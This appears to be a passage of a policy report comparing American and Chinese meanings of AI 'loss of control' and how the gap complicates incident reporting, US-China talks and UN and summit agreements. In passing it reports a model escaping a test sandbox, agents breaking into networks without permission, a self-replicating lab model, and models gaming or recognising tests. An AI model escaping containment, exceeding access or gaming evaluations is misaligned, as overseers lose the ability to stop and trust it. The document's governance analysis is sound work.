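The best-known federal guidance, the risk management framework from the standards institute NIST, concerns how AI systems are operated. Like China's framework, it is voluntary. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* quotes the NIST framework's list of practical safety measures, which includes "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems". The October 2026 practices on control incidents are also operational, because they concern what an agent does.

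President Trump has used "control" in a different sense, to mean the government's control over AI companies. On 14 September 2026, he wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, and said that the government already had great power over AI companies, according to TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*. Such power would not help much if the companies could not control their systems.

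A month later, Trump came closer to the threshold reading. According to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*, he told a rally that superintelligence "can become too 'super'" and that people needed to watch it. This implies that AI could be too capable, but the remark was improvised and is weak evidence of American policy. In September, he had called fears that AI could destroy humanity a myth.

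Trump signed an order in September that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*. Some researchers define loss of control in terms of superintelligence in its usual, much narrower sense. If American officials now call an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence", a Chinese reader can't infer from the word that they are discussing a capability threshold.

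Some members of Congress use the threshold reading more consistently. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders spoke of AI "becoming independent of human control", and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to ban superintelligence. They were speaking for themselves, not for Congress or the government.

### Whether each country has its own meaning

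A popular view is that "loss of control" means a threshold to Americans and an operational failure to the Chinese. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis in OhmyNews, similarly argues that the United States regulates by how powerful a model is and China by what an AI does. As evidence, it cites proposals in Congress for kill switches and a ban on superintelligence, and the agent rules in Framework 3.0. Those rules would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for risky operations, and withdraw its credentials when it goes out of service.

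Li's definition and the May 2026 policy on agents support this view. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, found that Chinese officials regarded the risk as abstract. But Sullivan left office in January 2025, well before the incidents that Framework 3.0 describes. Officials who find a risk abstract may also understand what the other side means and simply consider the risk remote.

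The Chinese texts that contradict the popular view are too prominent to be exceptions. The framework has contained a threshold scenario since its first version, and OhmyNews itself notes that version 3.0 includes the catastrophic risks that concern Americans. In February 2026, Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), that training AI on human feedback would probably not work for superintelligence, and that slowing down a little was better than rushing into irreparable danger. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English under the heading "Better slow than sorry".

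Chinese commentators also reason about recursive self-improvement much as Americans do. An article republished in Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) warns that society must prepare safeguards in advance, because the danger could grow faster than people can respond. It proposes five levels of regulation. These would place no extra limits on ordinary research assistance, require a special licence for AI that does most of the research, and in principle forbid unsupervised development of fully self-improving AI. The article has no official standing, but it shows that the threshold reading is present in Chinese discussion too.

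The kind of document predicts the meaning better than its country of origin does.

| Kind of text | American examples | Chinese examples | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for people who build or run AI | NIST's framework, the October 2026 practices | The May 2026 policy on agents | Operational |
| Warnings about future AI | Statements by Sanders and Ansari | The scenario in Framework 2.0, Zeng's interview | Threshold |

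This pattern makes sense because a company needs to know what to do when an agent disobeys today, whereas a warning about the future must describe something that hasn't happened. Exceptions include the American companies that use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards they need now, and the Shanghai framework, whose yellow lines do much the same in China.

The popular view probably comes from comparing American companies with Chinese regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic talk a lot about self-improving AI, while Chinese agencies write rules for agents. But the Chinese government has published a more explicit threshold scenario than any in the American federal texts described here.

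Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" because it suspects that calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested a simpler reason for the difference. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If he is right, the two countries' priorities should converge as Chinese models improve. An early sign of this is a report in The Straits Times that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a British test sandbox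 in August 2026.

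## Why the difference makes US-China talks harder

Both American and Chinese texts use "loss of control" in both senses, so a negotiator can't infer from a speaker's nationality which one the speaker means. The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not published what counts as an incident.

### The official record

The first US-China government talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing treated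 the talks as part of a broader effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the Biden administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because it was staffed by generalists who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. But the effect of staffing is hard to separate from the effect of the change of president, and Geopolitechs reports that the American side did include senior officials who worked on AI safety.

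In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, officials described the new talks in at least three ways. China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised discussions on keeping powerful models from non-state groups, and President Trump mentioned "guardrails" (Elmgren and Koh, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*). Loss of control was already a subject of unofficial talks. Shortly before the summit, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren traveled to China to make the American case on that risk, and they came away believing there was a basis for structured dialogue (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026).

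*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official US-China talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the talks had taken place by 24 September. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both accounts.

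| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What the new channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. Researchers use the term more narrowly than the White House, which clearly means AI in general. In the researchers' sense, the American text would set up a channel for incidents that cannot happen yet.

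On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on China's official news agency, reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

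Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum limits. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Chinese-language report *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026).

Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

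It is still unconfirmed whether officials also held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for November. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it, or officials may have met without publicizing it.

### Three events and one promise

A hypothetical agreement shows what the missing definition could do. The two governments promise to tell each other promptly about "any loss of control of an advanced AI system". In the following month, three things happen:

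- An agent researching customs rules enters a foreign government's portal without permission, and its developer's staff stop it within an hour.
- Researchers tell a model to copy itself across a sealed laboratory network and keep the copies running. It succeeds on every attempt.
- An extremist group persuades a publicly available chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent.

Under the operational reading, only the agent's intrusion counts as a loss of control. The laboratory model stayed within its authorised scope because researchers told it to replicate, and the chatbot served its user. An American official who followed the October practices on "control incidents" would probably report only the intrusion.

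An official who holds the threshold reading would worry most about the laboratory test. It is evidence of an ability that could make control impossible to recover, though it doesn't prove that people couldn't contain the model. The other cases would worry the official less, because the intruding agent was easy to stop and the chatbot need not be especially capable. This official might be Chinese or American. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control, and many Americans share that concern.

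The chatbot's answer fits a different meaning of "loss of control", which version 2.0 of the Chinese framework uses for losing control over weapons knowledge. A Chinese official who relied on that passage would report the nerve agent case. An American counterpart would call it misuse and might not think this agreement requires reporting it.

If the American side reported only intrusions and the Chinese side reported only dangerous test results, each would keep the promise as it understood it, but neither would learn of the events it most wanted to know about.

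Three analysts suggested more specific triggers to VOA, an American government broadcaster, in October 2026. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on events that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI.

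| | Agent enters portal | Model replicates in a test | Group obtains weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational reading | Report | No report | No report |
| Threshold reading | No report | Report | No report |
| Control of weapons knowledge | No report | No report | Report |
| Triolo's trigger | Report | No report | No report |
| Chan's trigger | Only if it does serious harm | No report | Only after serious harm |
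| Sisson's categories | Covered if it happened during research | Covered only if the result was unexpected | Covered once the group attacks |

The analysts were naming likely subjects for a channel, not drafting a treaty, so the table may apply their words more strictly than they intended. Even so, an official who waited for serious harm would report none of the three events. Triolo's trigger gives the same results here as the operational reading, but it is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether control was lost.

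### A report can reveal a capability

The governments may have reasons to stay silent even if they agree on a definition. Under the threshold definition, a government would have to reveal what a model can do to give a useful warning, and a rival wants that information.

For example, an American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, according to Asia Society. Security agencies then test the models' cyber abilities against a secret benchmark. The benchmark is secret because publishing the level that causes concern could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. A promise to tell Beijing whenever a model reached that level would undo much of this secrecy.

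A government could also reveal its progress by staying silent. Suppose the two governments agreed on five levels of self-replication and promised to notify each other whenever a model reached a new level. If Washington announced level three in March and nothing more by September, Beijing would know that the best American models had reached level three but not level four. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. That would make such information valuable.

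Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed, reveals less than exchanging results. But a developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to pass or fail them, so the governments would probably have to withhold some details.

### A report can admit a fault

Under the operational reading, a report of loss of control is an admission that a company or agency failed to supervise its own system. The other government could use the admission in propaganda or demand compensation. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal, had already blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's weak attention to safety.

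A crude model shows when a government would report anyway. Let *a* be the cost of admitting an incident, *d* the cost if the other side discovers it later, and *p* the chance of discovery. Reporting is cheaper when

*a* < *p* × *d*

If being found out would harm a government five times as much as admitting an incident, it should report whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. An intrusion leaves traces on the other country's computers, so the chance of discovery might be 60%, and the government should report it. A test on a sealed network leaves no such traces, and if the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected harm from silence is a tenth of the harm from reporting.

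A voluntary channel would therefore tend to carry reports of operational incidents, whichever definition the governments adopted. The recipient would also be least likely to hear about the incidents that would be hardest for it to find itself.

Elmgren and Koh would make notification voluntary, restrict it to technical facts and leave questions of blame to other channels, so that admitting a problem is less damaging. This might help between governments, but a company would still worry about lawsuits at home if its report became public.

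### A malfunction can look like an attack

When an AI agent breaks into a power company, its engineers see stolen passwords and altered files. They may be unable to tell whether a foreign government ordered the intrusion or a foreign company caused it by mistake. Tsinghua CISS warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents could be mistaken for intentional escalation. The researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how the US or China would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

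A notice that an intrusion was a malfunction helps only if the recipient believes it, and the recipient may doubt it because an attacker could make the same claim. Suppose that of 1,000 serious intrusions from one country into the other, 900 are deliberate and 100 are malfunctions. The responsible government reports 80 of the malfunctions and falsely reports 45 of the attacks (5%) as malfunctions. Of its 125 notices, 64% are true. If it lied about 20% of the attacks, or 180, only 31% of its notices would be true.

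The channel would also give the recipient more reason to treat an unannounced intrusion as an attack. With no channel, 10% of intrusions are malfunctions. With the channel and the lower rate of lying, 875 intrusions come without a notice, and only 20 of them, about 2%, are malfunctions.

The difference in definitions could do the most harm in incident reporting. A government that held the threshold reading might not report an AI agent's intrusion because it saw no loss of control. The other government, expecting a report of every such malfunction, could take the silence as evidence of hostility.

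Notices would be more credible if they gave the recipient something it could check. The sender might list the passwords the agent stole and the agent's internet addresses, so that the recipient could lock the agent out. An attacker would be reluctant to send such a list, because it would end the attack.

### Control by whom

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI safety, warns that an agreement "based on terms the countries define differently carries little weight". His example is Xi's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". Xi's aim might be to protect users, or to protect China's technology industry and its national security against foreign threats.

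If both governments promised to keep AI controllable, China could claim to have met the promise by replacing foreign models with Chinese ones, and the United States could claim the same by giving its own government more power over AI companies. Neither step would make it easier to stop an AI agent that ignored instructions.

In the understanding on military decisions, "control" has yet another meaning, that a person takes part in a decision. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer could approve every strike and still have little control over the AI that chose the targets, if nobody had time to check its choices. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not yet decided which operations are important enough for the rule to cover.

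### Expertise without authority

Asia Society attributes much of the difficulty to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models are usually not the people who can make binding decisions about them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026, the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for a while.

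Other agencies have some of what CAISI lacks. The National Security Agency has influence and cyber expertise, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward choice for early talks with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Treasury has led the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations that Bessent runs, but it does not usually work on AI and his staff is small.

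In China, responsibility lies with the internet regulator, several economic and science ministries, the foreign ministry, the security services and the army. A network of technical institutes, CnAISDA, also takes part. Asia Society finds no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

The gap would matter as soon as an agent entered a Chinese portal. CAISI might understand the agent's logs, but the State Department would be the natural choice to contact Beijing. Neither might be able to make the developer hand over the logs. The Chinese diplomat who took the call would need an engineer to judge whether the explanation was plausible. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert.

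Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff. The State Department could work with CAISI, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the internet regulator. Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules that make major companies report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that such rules would help but wouldn't wait for them, because AI risks are growing quickly and setting up a channel takes time.

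Even with better institutions, CAISI and the Chinese regulator could understand each other's test results perfectly and still disagree about whether a result was a loss of control, and so about what to report. But technical staff would be much more likely to notice the disagreement before a crisis.

### Which subjects look possible

Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible subjects for a government dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 dialogues. They scored each subject from 1 to 5 for its feasibility and its value in reducing serious risks.

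Both groups broadly thought cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could succeed. The former officials gave only two subjects more than a 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. On feasibility and value combined, the leading subjects were:

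- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse;
- risks from non-state groups;
- nuclear risk.

These results are suggestive at best. Kimmel recruited the experts through his own contacts and referrals, and none of the seven former officials had served the Chinese government. The groups are also so small that changing one former official's score from 1 to 5 would raise that group's average by almost 0.6.

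The leading subjects are still informative because three of them concern the kind of danger in the nerve agent example. The two countries' texts differ on whether that event counts as a loss of control, but both governments want to keep such weapons from terrorists. Asia Society similarly expects early measures to cover cybersecurity and biological misuse, and to extend to loss of control and recursive self-improvement only in the most optimistic scenario.

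### A proposal for a standing dialogue

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body that would develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would support it.

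Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular meetings between the American and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. Routine meetings would also let officials discuss disputed cases, such as a successful replication test, before either government had to decide whether to report one.

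A drawback of the military precedent is that political disputes can disrupt military dialogues. China suspended several after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts for an incident channel because they expect military bodies to be more sensitive to political shocks. Under the standing dialogue, physical military incidents would go through existing defence channels, which would partly address this problem.

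Elmgren and Koh also define an AI incident without using the phrase "loss of control". In their definition, an incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The contained intrusion and the laboratory test would not qualify. The nerve agent case might, if the group seemed close to making the weapon.

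### Whether the talks need a shared definition

The case for defining the term first is that if neither government knows what it must report, neither can show that the other failed to report it, and each will probably choose the interpretation that requires the least of it. Defining the term would also expose disagreements while they were still harmless. Shared definitions come first in Godek and Elmgren's list of functions.

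But officials could spend years on a definition. Kimmel points out that both sides may want to be seen talking while doing nothing, so a government might even prefer the delay. Even a shared definition is not enough if nobody can check whether an event meets it. In 2015, China and the United States promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel thinks the agreement was unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

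The governments could instead agree on a list of events and leave "loss of control" undefined. A first list might include:

- an agent from one country entering a government or infrastructure network in the other without permission;
- a copy of a frontier model running for more than a day on computers its developer cannot shut down;
- the theft of a frontier model's weights by a non-state group;
- credible evidence that a violent group has obtained weapons instructions from a model.

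The US and China have some precedent for agreeing on substance without agreeing on terms. Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons without needing a general theory of control. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel even though their texts used different names for the technology. McGlynn, Ding et al. (2025) compared more than 40 AI policy documents from both countries in their original languages and found areas of strong and moderate overlap despite the political conflict.

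Alternatively, Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the talks around the International AI Safety Report's three categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. The nerve agent case would then count as misuse and the intrusion as a malfunction, whatever either side called them in its own texts.

A list would still need definitions of terms such as "infrastructure", although negotiators could settle these with examples more easily than the meaning of "control". It would also miss events that nobody foresaw, so the governments would have to revise it regularly. An official writing a list in 2024 would probably not have included hundreds of agents coordinating a break-in through a secret message board.

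More seriously, the list above omits the laboratory test, the event that matters most on the threshold reading. Adding it would mean revealing a capability. The governments could instead discuss dangerous capabilities separately and in general terms. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends this in arguing for a modest exchange of technical practices without formal negotiation.

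How much the governments need to define depends on what they want to agree on. They can compare testing methods without a shared definition, and they can notify each other of incidents using a list of what to report. To limit what companies may build, each side would have to know which models were forbidden. If Trump's "joint guardrails" turned out to be limits on capability, the two governments would need a common threshold and a way to measure models against it.

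Others would say that words matter much less than mistrust and rivalry, since agreed definitions would not have got American calls to China answered in past crises. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the hotline to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary.

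Mistrust also affects the AI talks directly. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. McGuire thinks the relationship may not be able to support much more than the modest results of the September summit.

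This view explains why the governments are unlikely to sign an ambitious treaty, but definitions still matter. Rivals need precise terms more than friends do, because they are less likely to excuse an ambiguous silence. If the duty to report is unclear, a government may never make the call. A list of events that must be reported could fix that even while the rivalry continues, though mistrust may still stop the other government from answering.

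## Why the difference makes multilateral agreement harder

When American and Chinese officials discuss loss of control, they represent the two countries whose companies build most frontier models. Most other countries have no such companies, and many of their governments would rather discuss who gets to use AI. The joint texts that dozens of countries have signed either treat control vaguely or leave it out.

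### What governments signed at the summits

Four international AI summits between 2023 and 2026 each produced a joint text.

| Text | Wording on control | Reading it permits | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | Either | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Mainly threshold | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
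| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | Neither in particular | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | Neither in particular | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, China, the UK and Russia |

The full phrase in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An "issue" could be anything from an agent that spends an hour on the wrong server to a system that nobody can ever bring back under control. The threshold reading fits the surrounding text better, because that text concerns the most capable models and potentially catastrophic harm. The reference to alignment also makes the phrase narrower than the operational reading, which includes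 failures unrelated to a system's goals.

Six months later, in Seoul, ministers were much more specific. In their statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it were able or inclined to evade human oversight. It might do so by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit permission.

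Because the wording is "capability or propensity", a model that could evade oversight raises the concern even if it never tries to, as on the threshold reading. The reference to permission is closer to the operational reading, since a model that copies itself without permission has left its authorised scope. But the wording omits failures in which the system evades nothing, such as when nobody has connected the stop button.

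The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The UK government announced this as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' statement expresses only an "ambition" to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris, so the lack of thresholds in the Paris statement did not break a commitment.

That statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), prioritizes access, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. It calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" but does not mention control or oversight. It praises the first two summits and notes the resulting voluntary commitments without restating them. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

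Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later. The declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". It doesn't mention control, oversight or safety. The day before its release, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Aletihad (2026). He could still support the declaration because it contains no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out.

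The number of signatories roughly tripled as the wording on control disappeared, but the later summits also had different hosts, themes and guests, so vaguer wording may not explain the increase. The first two texts make a better comparison. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 25 also signed the more specific Seoul statement, as did Mexico and New Zealand. The more specific wording therefore hardly changed the total, but the Seoul list lacks China, one of the two countries that matter most for frontier models. The statement doesn't explain China's absence, so the absence is weak evidence that China objected to the wording.

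### The United Nations panel

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue. The panel has 40 members from around the world, including two each from the United States and China. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses "loss of control" in both senses. It warns that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows as people give agents more freedom to act. This is close to the operational reading, because people could lose control of one agent for an afternoon. It also warns, in line with the threshold reading, that automated AI research could make loss of control more likely, since it is harder to control systems that "might eventually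 outsmart humans".

The panel's most useful finding for negotiators is that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations about intervention, reversibility and accountability. An international standard could set these expectations, for example by requiring that a hospital be able to stop its scheduling agent within five minutes and undo a day's changes within an hour. The panel also warns that having a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the result. It recommends assigning people to work that is uncertain, needs ethical judgement, depends heavily on context or cannot yet be verified by machines.

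Press reports show how easily one meaning turns into another. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Rudaw (2026) reported a warning that there is no scientific guarantee AI will remain under human control. *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, said there was no guarantee against catastrophic harm. The panel worries about all three outcomes, but the claims are different. An agent can violate an instruction without doing any harm and while people can still stop it.

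The report is not binding. Members of the body that wrote it serve in a personal capacity, and a disclaimer states that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

A week after the panel published its report, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). One of the themes was "robust human oversight of AI systems", as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports. That wording fits the operational reading, because human oversight can apply to simple systems as well as powerful ones.

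But most governments' first concern was capacity-building rather than oversight. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN press release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

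The legal scholars looked for common ground in the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, nor did the statements of Japan and Türkiye. The scholars also found very little about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace and security. They thought the Dialogue could produce commitments on one recurring theme, universal access to AI.

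*Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives a similar impression. It reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke about people without access to AI and about protecting children from manipulation. General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock spoke about sexual deepfakes, nearly all of which target women and girls. The article doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

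### Why a threshold can seem remote or self-serving

Figures from the United Nations panel help explain these priorities. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. A ban on models above some level of capability would therefore restrict a few companies in two countries. Most other governments lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they could not check whether those companies complied.

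Suppose a country without an AI industry can afford to train 20 officials. They could learn to test frontier models for self-replication, or to investigate scams that use AI to imitate relatives' voices and empty people's mobile-money accounts. The country's citizens lose savings to these scams every week, so a minister could accept the whole argument for the threshold reading and still reasonably choose the scam training.

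Other harms are just as immediate. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It also notes that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data.

A threshold can seem self-serving because the companies that warn about it are also best able to meet rules based on it. If a licence to build more capable models required a year of expensive tests, OpenAI or Google could pay for them, but a new company in Nigeria or Brazil probably could not.

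Restrictions on publishing model weights would raise a similar suspicion. A country can run a published model on its own computers, keep sensitive data at home and go on using the model if its relations with the developer's government break down. The panel recognises this advantage but notes that developers cannot monitor how published models are used or intervene against misuse. A rule that makes models easier to recall could make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. The panel warns that countries in this position may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Their officials may therefore ask who would exercise the "human control" that others propose.

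These are good reasons to distrust a badly designed rule, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. A system that copied itself across the internet would not stay in the countries that built it. Governments also don't divide neatly into rich ones that fear loss of control and poor ones that want access. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the Seoul wording on evading oversight, while an American official rejected global governance.

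The operational reading may give these governments a stronger interest in the subject. A clinic that uses a foreign company's AI agent needs to know whether its own staff can stop the agent or must first contact the company. Training local officials to run shutdown drills would improve control over AI and count as capacity-building.

### "Meaningful human control" over weapons

Diplomats at the UN already use the word "control" in talks on autonomous weapons, which they have held since 2014 under a treaty on conventional arms. Many of them want to require "meaningful human control", which means that people should exercise real judgement over the use of force, including what to attack, when, and whether the attack is lawful. American policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

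An officer who approves 200 targets in half an hour has nine seconds for each and exercises little judgement. But if the targeting software works as intended and stops whenever the officer tells it to, nobody has lost control of it in either sense of the term.

The opposite can happen too. An officer studies one target for a day, has good reasons to approve the attack, and launches a drone. Civilians then arrive, and the drone does not respond to an order to turn back. The officer used human judgement in approving the attack but has now lost control of the drone. Many people would say that meaningful human control has also failed, because it should include the ability to call off an attack.

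The summits kept the two subjects apart. A note on the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the text to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. If a UN text called only for "human control of AI", some delegations could read it as a rule about choosing targets and others as a rule about shutting down agents. Negotiators could avoid this by always stating what people are supposed to control, whether the use of force or the AI system.

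### Scientists' statements and red lines

Scientists have found it easier than governments to agree on detailed texts. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting that led to a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and government safety institutes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) avoids much of the ambiguity by describing some AI capabilities and behaviour as "control-undermining". One example is a model's ability to recognise a test, which already makes safety testing harder and which the paper also treats as an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios. People who hold either reading can therefore study the same behaviour without first agreeing whether anyone has lost control.

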